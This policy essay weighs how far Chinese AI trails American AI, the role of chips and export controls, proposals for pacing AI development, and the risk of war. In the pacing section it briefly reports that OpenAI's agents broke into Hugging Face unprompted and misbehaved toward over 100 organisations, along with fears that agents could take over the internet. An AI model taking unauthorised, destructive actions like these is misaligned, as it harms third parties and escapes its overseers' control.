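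Other researchers compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the gap with Epoch's index, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only hacking. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic and Sasha Baker of OpenAI gave their own estimates in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

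| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Chhabra, summer 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6 to 9 months |
| Baker, summer 2026 | Chinese and American models | About 6 months |
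| Barry, November 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

The open-weight figures are only a rough guide to how far China is behind. Chinese companies make the best open models, but Raschka finds that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the frontier, so the lag in open models partly reflects what companies choose to publish. The figures also leave out closed Chinese models, and Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best work private.

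The estimated gap depends even more on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro, it was about level with American models only two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both results can be accurate because the gap varies from test to test. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But DeepSeek's model scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a non-public test of abstract reasoning, and 44% to 78% on a non-public test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, even by accident, but private tests are harder to prepare for.

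CAISI is not neutral, because its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which DeepSeek had no reason to do. DeepSeek admitted to being three to six months behind, according to The Cipher Brief.

In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were roughly 13 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in what the models can do.

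The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind Kimi, launched K3.1 Pro 52 days after Anthropic released a model with the same score on Raschka's index. By the time Moonshot published the weights, the gap was 64 days, and a month later it was 93, because no better open model had appeared. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at launch on a different Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth on that index, with 55 points. By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

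scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, would reduce this problem by fitting a smooth line to each country's releases and comparing the lines. That helps with uneven release dates but not with models that companies have built and not released, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how far ahead those are.

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage rather than a time lag. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a "record-low" 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%. June's "record low" is more than twice April's figure, so these percentages measure different things. When two models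 both score in the nineties, a 3% gap is also weak evidence of how they compare on harder work.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, is a good example. Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its results in tests of coding the front end, the part of a program that users see. But Kimi was far behind the best American models in hacking tests by the British and American testing institutes, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi never gained full control, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

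### Whether the lag is shrinking

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that open models would catch up on December 3. But he also averaged the gap over 18 benchmarks and found that it had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index.

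Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, a lead of about 4.4 months. Open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5 months, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. Mozilla favours open models, though, and Dborin's line is a warning against extending such trends very far.

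The lag in hacking seems to have fallen. In July, UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). But Edwards and Emberson found that the general gap between open and closed models had grown slightly, from three months to four. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using the same benchmarks for every year, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. Overall, the lag has probably moved up and down by a few months since 2023, without clearly shrinking or growing.

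### Two years behind in computing power

The gap in computing power is much larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They also find that new capacity doubles every nine months worldwide. If China's additions, now about a seventh of America's, grow at that rate, they will reach the current American level in a little over two years. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent computers abroad, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

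Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Congress in April that domestic chips had nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025 (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Before 2023, the American company Nvidia had at least 90%. That is fast progress in a market that American rules have partly closed to Nvidia, but market share is a poor measure of total output. Huawei sells about half of China's domestic AI chips, and according to projections that Anthropic cites, it will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That ratio can halve even while Huawei's output grows, if Nvidia's output more than doubles.

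Chip factories are the main bottleneck. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, so they expose each chip several times on older equipment. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chan reports that Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Chan also reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

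American companies also have far more money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four largest American cloud companies, including Microsoft, planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it has added as much as the entire American grid has. American companies, meanwhile, struggle to find power for new data centres. Plentiful electricity already makes Huawei's less efficient systems easier to run, but it would matter more if China had enough chips to use it.

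Neither country clearly leads in adoption. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the American company Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for much of its customer service. But downloads bring in little money, and Ding doubts that China is better than the United States at getting AI widely used. China looks stronger in robots, where its factories and suppliers give it an advantage. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

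### How China keeps up with fewer chips

China is two years behind the United States in computing power but only months behind in models, because its laboratories get more out of each chip and borrow from American ones. Many Chinese models save computation by using only a small part of the network for each piece of text, and store numbers with less precision. American laboratories use these methods too, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research because chips are scarce there. Chinese laboratories publish much of this work, so American laboratories can borrow from them as well.

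Distillation is harder to measure. CNAS (2026) describes unauthorised distillation as a way around the chip shortage caused by export controls. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Chhabra said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped with distillation. He thinks the American lead would be 12 to 18 months without it.

If he is right, distillation has removed up to two-thirds of the lead. But he is an executive whose company wants the government to stop the practice, and his estimate can't be tested against what would have happened without it. Baker agrees that distillation helps, but thinks China's talented researchers would have very capable models without it. Chan also thinks it explains only part of their progress.

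Distillation alone would not let China overtake the United States, because it requires a better model to copy. As Chhabra points out, copying or stealing a model also would not relieve China's chip shortage.

### Whether the gap will widen

Anthropic expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI systems can use the same chips to help build their successors. A lead in chips would therefore also produce a lead in algorithms. Faster progress would also widen the gap in capability, even if China stayed the same length of time behind.

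If American companies kept their best models for their own research to prevent distillation, they would lose the income from selling them, and public benchmarks would understate their lead.

The record so far gives only limited support to the prediction. The United States has installed about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, yet Chinese models have mostly stayed less than nine months behind American ones. Evidently, more chips have not been enough to open a wide gap while ideas and model outputs spread freely. The record is weaker evidence about AI-run research, which has only recently become important and whose results would be easier to keep secret.

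China could also become more dangerous without catching up. *Red Lines*, a CNAS study of China's leading developers, recommends judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as how far behind they are. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model months behind the best American model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

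### Chip controls and the fear they cause

The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from making chips for Huawei and helped keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools, and tightened the rules a year later. Officials acted partly because they believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

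Policy in Trump's second term has been less consistent. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, then allowed them again that summer. In December Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200. His adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. By July 2026, however, Congress was preparing bills to further restrict both chips and chipmaking tools.

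Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run, because they persuaded Beijing to build a complete domestic supply chain. Anthropic replies that China's big chip programmes began years before the controls and still have not produced enough good chips. Chhabra thinks that without the controls China might now be ahead. The controls can have both the short-run and the long-run effect, and which matters more depends on how soon AI affects national power, as in Ding's argument about the 2028 deadline.

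The controls may also make conflict more likely. In an essay on the stakes of the AI race, Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, describes a cycle of escalation. The United States takes harsher measures to hold back Chinese AI, China mobilises the state to close the gap, and each response justifies the next. A cornered China would look for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes that China could also apply economic pressure through its control of raw materials, magnets and batteries that American manufacturers need.

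This fits Fearon's account of preventive war, because a policy of holding the follower back is evidence about what the leader will demand later. A promise of non-interference, like the one Aschenbrenner wants to offer, would be harder to believe from a government that had spent years restricting China's access to chips. But the controls may also keep China from becoming strong enough to tempt the leader into attacking first. China wanted its own chip industry and control of Taiwan long before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of its behaviour. They probably raise Chinese fears, but nobody has shown by how much.

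### What Beijing wants from AI

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to build AGI. The official plans are mostly consistent with this. The main one, the AI+ initiative of 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It sets a target of 70% use of AI agents, applications and devices by 2027, though what counts as use is vague. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, does mention exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term also suggests a technology with many uses, and the wording commits the government to very little. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

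Published plans might not mention a secret project, so actions are better evidence. A state racing to superintelligence with scarce chips would probably gather them in a few places, as the United States gathered its scientists and uranium in the 1940s. Transformer finds no concerted move by China to do this. Much of the money is going elsewhere. Robots and other physical uses of AI are a key target of a new $138 billion state-backed investment fund.

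The evidence that China is racing comes mainly from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have spoken of pursuing AGI, and Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, repeated the aim in a memo to staff in July 2026. Rhodium Group concludes that China "has not abandoned the frontier race", even though it competes mainly on deployment. Since its 2017 plan, the government has aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Chhabra adds that the Communist Party's Politburo has held a session devoted to AI, which he takes as a sign of how strategically important Xi Jinping considers the technology.

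China's choices reflect its shortages as well as its aims. A government without enough chips to lead in the largest models has good reason to emphasise efficiency and adoption, whatever it would prefer. Chan attributes this emphasis to both constraints and policy. If Chinese factories overcame the shortage, Beijing might decide that it wanted superintelligence, and current evidence does not rule that out.

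China could also be a near-peer without seeking superintelligence. A company that wants to sell cheap, capable models has to follow the frontier closely, and the government could take over its work later. But China's intent matters a great deal to how it would behave in a crisis. Officials who see AI as something like electricity have little reason to bomb a data centre to stop a rival from getting it first.

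### A race made in America?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". One of his co-authors argues in Transformer that American companies have used the Chinese threat to ask for contracts and subsidies and to oppose regulation, often with little evidence of what China was doing. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

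In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had large Pentagon contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". He also co-wrote, with two others, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a bid for dominance, so positions in this debate do not always match commercial interests. Transformer is not entirely detached either, as it discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the institutions that shaped the Biden policy its article criticises.

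Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race will cause one. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, finds that a January 2026 order on military AI assumes an arms race, and argues that outsiders cannot check who is ahead because the figures come from people who profit from them. Chinese officials can also read such orders. After the White House published a plan in 2025 that began by declaring a race for global dominance, a participant at a Shanghai conference said the plan had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

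This account is persuasive about how Americans came to talk about a race, but it doesn't settle whether there is one. A warning can serve a company's interests and still be correct. Chinese laboratories are only months behind, and they want AGI. Others think Beijing is racing for something else. An October 2025 opinion piece, Daily Caller (2025), argues that China is competing to win through price, scale and state support, and is already ahead in areas such as online shopping and social media. On that view, China is a determined rival but is not rushing to superintelligence, and the case for racing to superintelligence depends on a rival that is.

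*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misjudge Beijing's capabilities. It compares their fear to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was lower still. The United States was well ahead but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to offset Soviet weakness.

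The parallel with the missile gap works well for computing power, where the American advantage is large and the fear of losing it seems exaggerated. It works less well for models, because the measured lag is small and American officials already know they are ahead. Exaggerated estimates may also be harder to correct this time, because satellites can't measure how capable a model is the way they could count missile launchers. The Soviet Union did catch up in missiles by about 1970, perhaps partly because of the American build-up, so analysts who were badly wrong about 1961 would have been right about a later decade.

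### What a misjudgment would cost

Misjudging the other side's effort can start a race that neither side wants. In one version of Katzke and Futerman's game, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 0. Suppose the true chance that China holds back is 80%, but American officials think it is 30%. They expect 3 from restraint and 3.4 from racing, so they race. China sees this and races too, and each ends up with 1. With accurate beliefs, the United States would have expected 8 from restraint and 7.4 from racing, and would have held back.

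This example illustrates Ó hÉigeartaigh's self-fulfilling prophecy with numbers, and it holds only if both countries would rather hold back together than win alone. If a lone winner gets 12, correcting the mistake about China would change nothing. People who expect a large prize for winning therefore have less reason to care whether Beijing is racing today.

Misjudging the gap affects how carefully the leader develops its AI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.6 ahead of a bitter enemy can choose a safety level of 0.6, for a 40% chance of disaster. If it wrongly thinks it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%, even though the follower is too far behind to justify the cut in safety. If the leader is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is 0.6 ahead, it chooses 0.6, and the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4.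 The chance of disaster is then about 60%, and the leader has lost the race. A government that cares mainly about winning will therefore prefer to overestimate its rival, even when that makes a disaster more likely.

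## Whether restraint would steady the race or forfeit the lead

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei had long argued that democracies should stay ahead of China, and he still thinks so. He changed his mind about speed because AI systems were doing much more of the work of building their successors, progress had sped up sharply since the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

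He calls his proposal *pacing*. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Each company would let these evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

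In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticises the passage in which Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down on their own only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks that would be a grave danger, because the Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent and, if they avoided disaster, could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with drones.

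Under this rule, Amodei's plan would gain too little time. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But most estimates put the American lead at three to nine months, so democracies that slowed down alone could gain nine months at most. To gain more, they would need China to slow down too or a longer lead.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls on the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His outline for American legislation includes a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely. He also responds briefly to the objection that China will not slow down. As Mowshowitz summarises the response in *On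 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei is inconsistent to fear that AI will escape human control and then assume that it will obey the Chinese government. This criticism is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes allows for Chinese projects losing control of their AI. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Beijing might fear that it was running out of time to act. Using the American lead to work on safety would narrow the gap and might calm that fear, but tighter export controls would widen the gap again.

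### What nine times the computing power would buy

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has a large enough lead to pace itself even if China doesn't. Pacing means running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power that laboratories use for it, while continuing to put AI to use. Parrack sees the main American advantage as a lead of several years in computing power, about nine to one, and thinks the lead of a few months in models matters less.

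A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns in research, Parrack estimates that the American laboratory is about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. It could match the Chinese laboratory's speed with 29% of its computing power and use the other 71% for safety, security and customers. If it used 57% for research, twice as much as the Chinese laboratory, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast by the same estimate, and its lead would grow.

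If that is right, Amodei's rule is too strict. Under the rule, each month of slowing counts as a month of lead lost, but a laboratory nearly twice as fast as its rival could run at just over half speed indefinitely without losing any of its lead.

The record of the past two years does not fit this estimate well, though. If American laboratories had been 1.9 times as fast over that period, their lead would have grown by more than 21 months, but it has only moved up and down by a few months. Either Chinese laboratories borrow enough from American ones to make up the difference, or computing power adds less speed than Parrack thinks. Parrack plausibly expects it to add more as AI does more of the research. Parrack also wants laboratories to use the time gained by pacing to protect themselves against theft and distillation, since a lead is of little use if China can quickly copy it. And if borrowing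 keeps China close, slowing down would set the United States back less than it seems to, because Chinese laboratories would have less to borrow.

Computing power is also useful outside research. Even if its models were no better than China's, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers or cyber defenders. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, and the United States, with nine units, uses the same amount. The United States then has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American laboratories each used as much for research as China did, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

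Parrack adds that pacing might not slow American companies much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents.

Parrack considers three ways in which the argument could fail. China might pool its computing power in a single project while American companies kept competing with one another. If the largest American company had a quarter of the American total, its advantage over a pooled Chinese project would be 2.25 to 1, and its research perhaps 1.5 times as fast, which would still leave a smaller margin. Export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down, which would be more serious because the nine-to-one ratio in computing power depends partly on those controls. The United States might also misjudge the gap and fall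 behind, and how much that would matter depends on whether it could catch up.

### Whether a lost lead is gone for good

Opponents of pacing, among them the defence executive Christian Brose and the columnist Marc Thiessen, hold that the United States could never recover a lost lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, likewise sides with Trump, who had posted on social media about winning the race. If a lost lead is permanent, even a small chance of losing it might outweigh a good deal of added safety. But losing control of a powerful AI could be just as permanent, so judging this argument requires some estimate of how likely each outcome is.

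Parrack's figures allow a rough test of the claim. If doubling an AI's capability doubles what each chip contributes to research, a laboratory with 3.5 times a rival's computing power would still do research faster as long as the rival's AI was less than 3.5 times as capable. The table converts this limit into the longest Chinese lead from which an American laboratory could catch up.

| Growth in capability per year | Longest recoverable Chinese lead |
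|---|---|
| 4 times | 11 months |
| 10 times | 6.5 months |
| 100 times | 3.3 months |

At fourfold growth, the United States could fall half a year behind and recover, but at hundredfold growth, a four-month lag could be permanent. This calculation is crude and leaves out copying, which helps whichever country is behind. Still, it suggests that Brose and Thiessen's claim is true only if AI research speeds up enormously, which is what Amodei wants to limit. If both countries limited the pace of research, neither would have much reason to fear falling slightly behind, but a country that did so alone would be taking the risk that opponents of pacing describe.

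The Trump administration has mostly sided with opponents of restraint. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump considers beating China the most important goal in AI. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although he had agreed with Xi days earlier to hold talks on the subject.

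Amodei notes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so it may do some good inside the companies. But it does nothing to reassure Beijing, which cannot check whether American companies are keeping a promise to their own president.

### Making a surprise attack less useful

Some strategists look for ways to make war less likely whichever country wins the race, and leave open which one should. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields. Many of its benefits would take years to appear, because people have to test discoveries and manufacture goods. Neither country would then gain dominance over the other in a single step. He worries more about a growing series of separate dangers, such as engineered diseases, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that cause harm on their own.

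Under his strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, roughly the reverse of MAIM. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with visible restraint, so that China did not expect to be subjugated. It would gather as much intelligence as it could about Chinese AI and keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind. Most importantly, it would become more resilient by dispersing, hiding and defending its data centres, improving its cybersecurity, and training the public and the operators of essential services to carry on through disruption.

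Frelinger and Mueller propose something similar in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry hard to disrupt and to prepare defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce, rather than try to win or slow the race. The country could then avoid disaster however the race went, and would keep its options open. They took the idea from the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became steadier as each superpower came to rely on forces that could survive an attack.

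Both strategies try to weaken the commitment problem without relying much on trust, by reducing what a surprise attack could achieve now and what a more advanced rival could do later. In the earlier bargaining example, the follower attacks because fighting now, with a 50% chance of winning, is worth 40 points to it and the leader can credibly offer only 38. If better-protected data centres cut that chance to 40%, fighting is worth 30 and the follower prefers the offer.

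The same protection can also backfire. If it helps the leader pull further ahead and cuts the follower's later chance from 20% to 10%, the leader can credibly offer only 29 and the follower attacks after all. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's advice against hardening AI projects. Protecting power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems raises fewer problems, because it makes a country harder to dominate without making it much better at dominating others. By this reasoning, the United States should want China to be resilient too.

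Resilience needs little verification because each country can test its own defences, but a promise not to attack is much harder to check. China would have to distinguish sabotage from accidents and ordinary spying, and would know that a later American president could withdraw the promise without losing anything. Chinese officials can also read American analysts such as Stokes, who want the Pentagon to work out what might justify strikes on Chinese data centres. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough and treats them as a base for further measures.

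Mazarr's strategy depends more on gradual AI progress than Frelinger and Mueller's does. He argues that seeing how uneven the progress is will calm leaders. The sharp acceleration that Amodei described in September is evidence against him, but it is not decisive, because faster laboratory research does not automatically speed up an army. Frelinger and Mueller's advice holds up better if Mazarr is wrong about speed, since they want the United States to be ready for any path to AGI. It would still be hard to build defences in time against a weapon that took only months to develop.

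### Showing that a lead will not become dominance

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, is about how the leading country could show that it will not exploit its lead. This is a clear case of the commitment problem, because the penalties and officials that restrain a government today may not do so once it is dominant.

A promise is therefore easier to believe if breaking it would take a long time and other countries would notice. A leading country could promise not to build the radar satellites, submarine-hunting drones and missile interceptors that a disarming strike would need. China could watch for satellites and interceptors going into orbit and, if Pimpale is right that the whole effort would take two to five years, would have some time to respond. It could be much less confident in a promise not to develop cyberweapons against its command networks,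 because software has no physical presence to photograph.

The leader could also keep the follower strong by sharing AI, or the wealth it produces, as they arrive. The two countries would not have to be equal. In the bargaining example, the follower's later chance of winning had to stay above about 22% if the leader could commit to sharing later gains, and above about 44% if it could not. A guarantee that protected only China's nuclear forces might therefore be enough with a reliable way to share the gains, but too little without one.

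Restraint is more credible if it begins while the gap is small. A near-peer can respond to a broken promise by racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Early restraint also requires the leader to give something up, so it reveals more about the leader's intentions than the settlement Aschenbrenner would offer once victory was clear. But the leader would have to accept that China might use what the leader shared to get ahead.

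### Guarantees built into chips

Countries can more easily believe promises about things they can count, and chips are the easiest part of an AI project to count. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such promises in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and developers would keep detailed records of their large training runs. Inspectors would repeat parts of a run to check that the records accounted for the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could gather a large undeclared supply.

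Random checks can expose cheating even when they cover a small share of chips. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. They would have no chance if the country had never declared those 1,000 chips. The scheme therefore depends heavily on a complete list of chips, which becomes harder to compile as China makes more of its own.

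Such checks mainly address private information, because each side would know more about the scale of the other's training. They could also support a promise to slow down, because the other side would probably catch cheating early. But they can't show how good the algorithms are, so a laboratory that found a much better training method could stay within a limit on computing power and still pull far ahead.

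China would also have to trust the devices. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied having built. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to include a way of checking where the chips are. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the bill. It might reduce smuggling, but it would monitor foreign buyers and not American laboratories. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Americans want chip monitoring to enforce their lead. A device that both countries had designed and could take apart would be easier to trust, although engineers who fully understood it might also learn how to defeat it.

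### Slowing down together

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in an October 2026 paper that an AI race aggravates several causes of war at once, including mutual overconfidence, tension over Taiwan and the temptation to automate nuclear launches. Building resilience or monitoring chips would help with only some of these dangers. A slower race would give both governments more time to deal with all of them, and would give the country that is behind less reason to fear that next year will be too late to act.

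A joint slowdown is also the hardest of these measures to verify. Each country would need to know that the other had slowed its secret projects as well as its public ones, and that the other's laboratories were not saving up ideas to use once the agreement ended. The country that is behind has another reason for doubt, because the leader may want the slowdown to preserve its lead.

For this reason, Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably by restricting what Chinese laboratories need, to encourage a deal in which both countries slow down. The threat could work by making refusal worse for China, but it might equally confirm Chinese fears about what a stronger United States would do. Salib's bargain is most promising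 if accepting it gives China lasting relief from the threat, which again raises the problem of whether China can rely on an American promise.

A leader that wanted a joint slowdown could let its rival catch up first, as the leading firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That would answer the complaint about second place, but it is almost the opposite of what Amodei proposes. He wants to talk to China about safety while using export controls to keep it behind. He can defend each policy separately, since the controls give the United States something to fall back on if talks fail. But the controls also make the offer of talks less convincing to China.

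Chinese researchers already express this kind of distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek that went viral in September. Liu writes the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently and expects AI to be just as good at it within a year. Liu mourns the loss of this hard-won skill but sees no point in slacking off, because other companies' models would develop anyway. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI cheaply and openly to everyone, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it.

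A single blog post doesn't establish Chinese policy, and Liu is as worried about companies as about countries. But Liu's reasoning closely matches the trust dilemma in Katzke and Futerman's model, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. American companies make the same argument about China. An American slowdown could change Liu's mind only if people at DeepSeek could see it, and most of what Amodei has promised takes place inside Anthropic, where it is hard for them to see.

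### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to much less than a slowdown. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the September summit in Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The White House published the summit's results late on September 25, and the Chinese State Council confirmed them the next day.

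*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official American and Chinese texts, which match closely. In both, the two countries agree to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The quoted passages do not limit AI development or provide for inspections.

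The leaders' remarks went further than the agreement and differed from each other. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes a summit with more pomp than substance, at which Xi said AI must develop under human control. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). These statements do not commit either government to anything.

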